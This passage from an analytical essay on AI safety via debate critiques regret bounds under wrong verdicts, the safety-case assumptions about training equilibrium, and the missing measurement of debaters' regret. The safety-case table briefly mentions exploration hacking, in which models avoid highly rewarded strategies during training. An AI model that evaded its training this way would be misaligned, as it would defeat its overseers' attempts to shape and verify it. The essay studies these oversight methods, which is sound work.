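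Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, there are many questions on which the proposer has to guess which argument will work, and a good responder beats it half the time. There is also one question whose answer is revealed by any debate. A proposer that keeps guessing on this question, even after seeing the answer, still has the lowest possible worst-case regret. If this question comes up in every round, that proposer is wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake.

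Lechner and colleagues conclude that training cooperative debaters might be promising. But the example doesn't show that opposition prevents learning, because a proposer that remembered the revealed answer would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake.

### A few wrong verdicts

Wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes even when debaters cooperate. Let d be the lowest limit on mistakes that the debaters can guarantee without randomizing when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of verifiers, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

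The example has one question and 4d possible arguments. If the answer is no, the verdict is always no. If the answer is yes, the verdict is yes only when either debater uses one secret argument. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so with correct verdicts they need 2d rounds to test them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make d mistakes.

Now suppose the first k verdicts that should be yes come out as no. The debaters have to try the secret argument k + 1 times before they see a yes, and until then they can't reliably tell which answer is correct. Over 4kd rounds they make about kd mistakes on average. When d is 10, five wrong verdicts lead to about 50 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every round, each additional wrong answer eventually adds only about one mistake.

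The example assumes that the errors hit the few informative verdicts, which random errors would rarely do. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized method that limits the damage by keeping the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd for any set of verifiers with a finite d.

Errors at random times can still be harmful if they always favor the wrong answer. In another example, the verifier gives the correct answer for three quarters of the pairs of arguments. Debaters that choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the verdict is always wrong in a randomly chosen third of the rounds, right and wrong verdicts become equally common, so the debaters learn nothing and are wrong half the time. Errors like these would not average out, although Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to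 do so.

### What the debate safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues divide their claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence they offer or ask for |
|---|---|
| Efficient models exist that are in approximate global equilibrium | A proof |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
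| Training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic time | Fast algorithms for small Stackelberg games, which they call weak evidence |
| Exploration hacking is the main remaining obstacle | None, because this is "mostly a hunch" |
| The models have not avoided highly rewarded strategies | Exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide |

They also say that they have no good evidence against gradient descent getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

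Diminishing returns in training can't show that debaters are within a small tolerance of equilibrium. If a developer measures progress with 10,000 debates at a time, chance alone typically moves a win rate near one half by about 0.005. The curve can look flat even when a debater could still gain several times the tolerance that a proof of honesty requires. Buhl and colleagues don't say how small the tolerance must be, so a developer using their argument would have to take it from the theorem for the chosen protocol and show that training had achieved it.

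After deployment, the developer would keep training the model through debates about its answers and actions. With a perfect training objective, the total harm over T decisions would grow only in proportion to √T, so the average harm per decision would shrink. But any remaining error rate adds harm in proportion to T. If the worst decision does 1 unit of harm and the developer retrains after every decision, the total harm over a million decisions with a perfect objective would be about 1,000 units, ignoring constant factors. An error rate of 2 percent can add another 20,000.

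### The missing measurement

No debate-training experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report how far the trained debaters were from their best responses. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues listed as an open question whether training reliably reaches equilibrium. They noted that most experiments had used one set of reading-comprehension questions and simple debates with few levels.

The experiment in *Playing Large Games* doesn't fill this gap, because it involved no training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of those questions. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters received noisy scores and sampled their replies at random. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test of the best of three variants). The paper reports the judge's accuracy instead of the debaters' regret.

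A developer could make a rough measurement by freezing each debater in turn, training the other further, and comparing the other's win rates before and after that training in new debates. If the win rate is near one half, about 39,000 debates with each version would be enough to detect a gain of 0.01.
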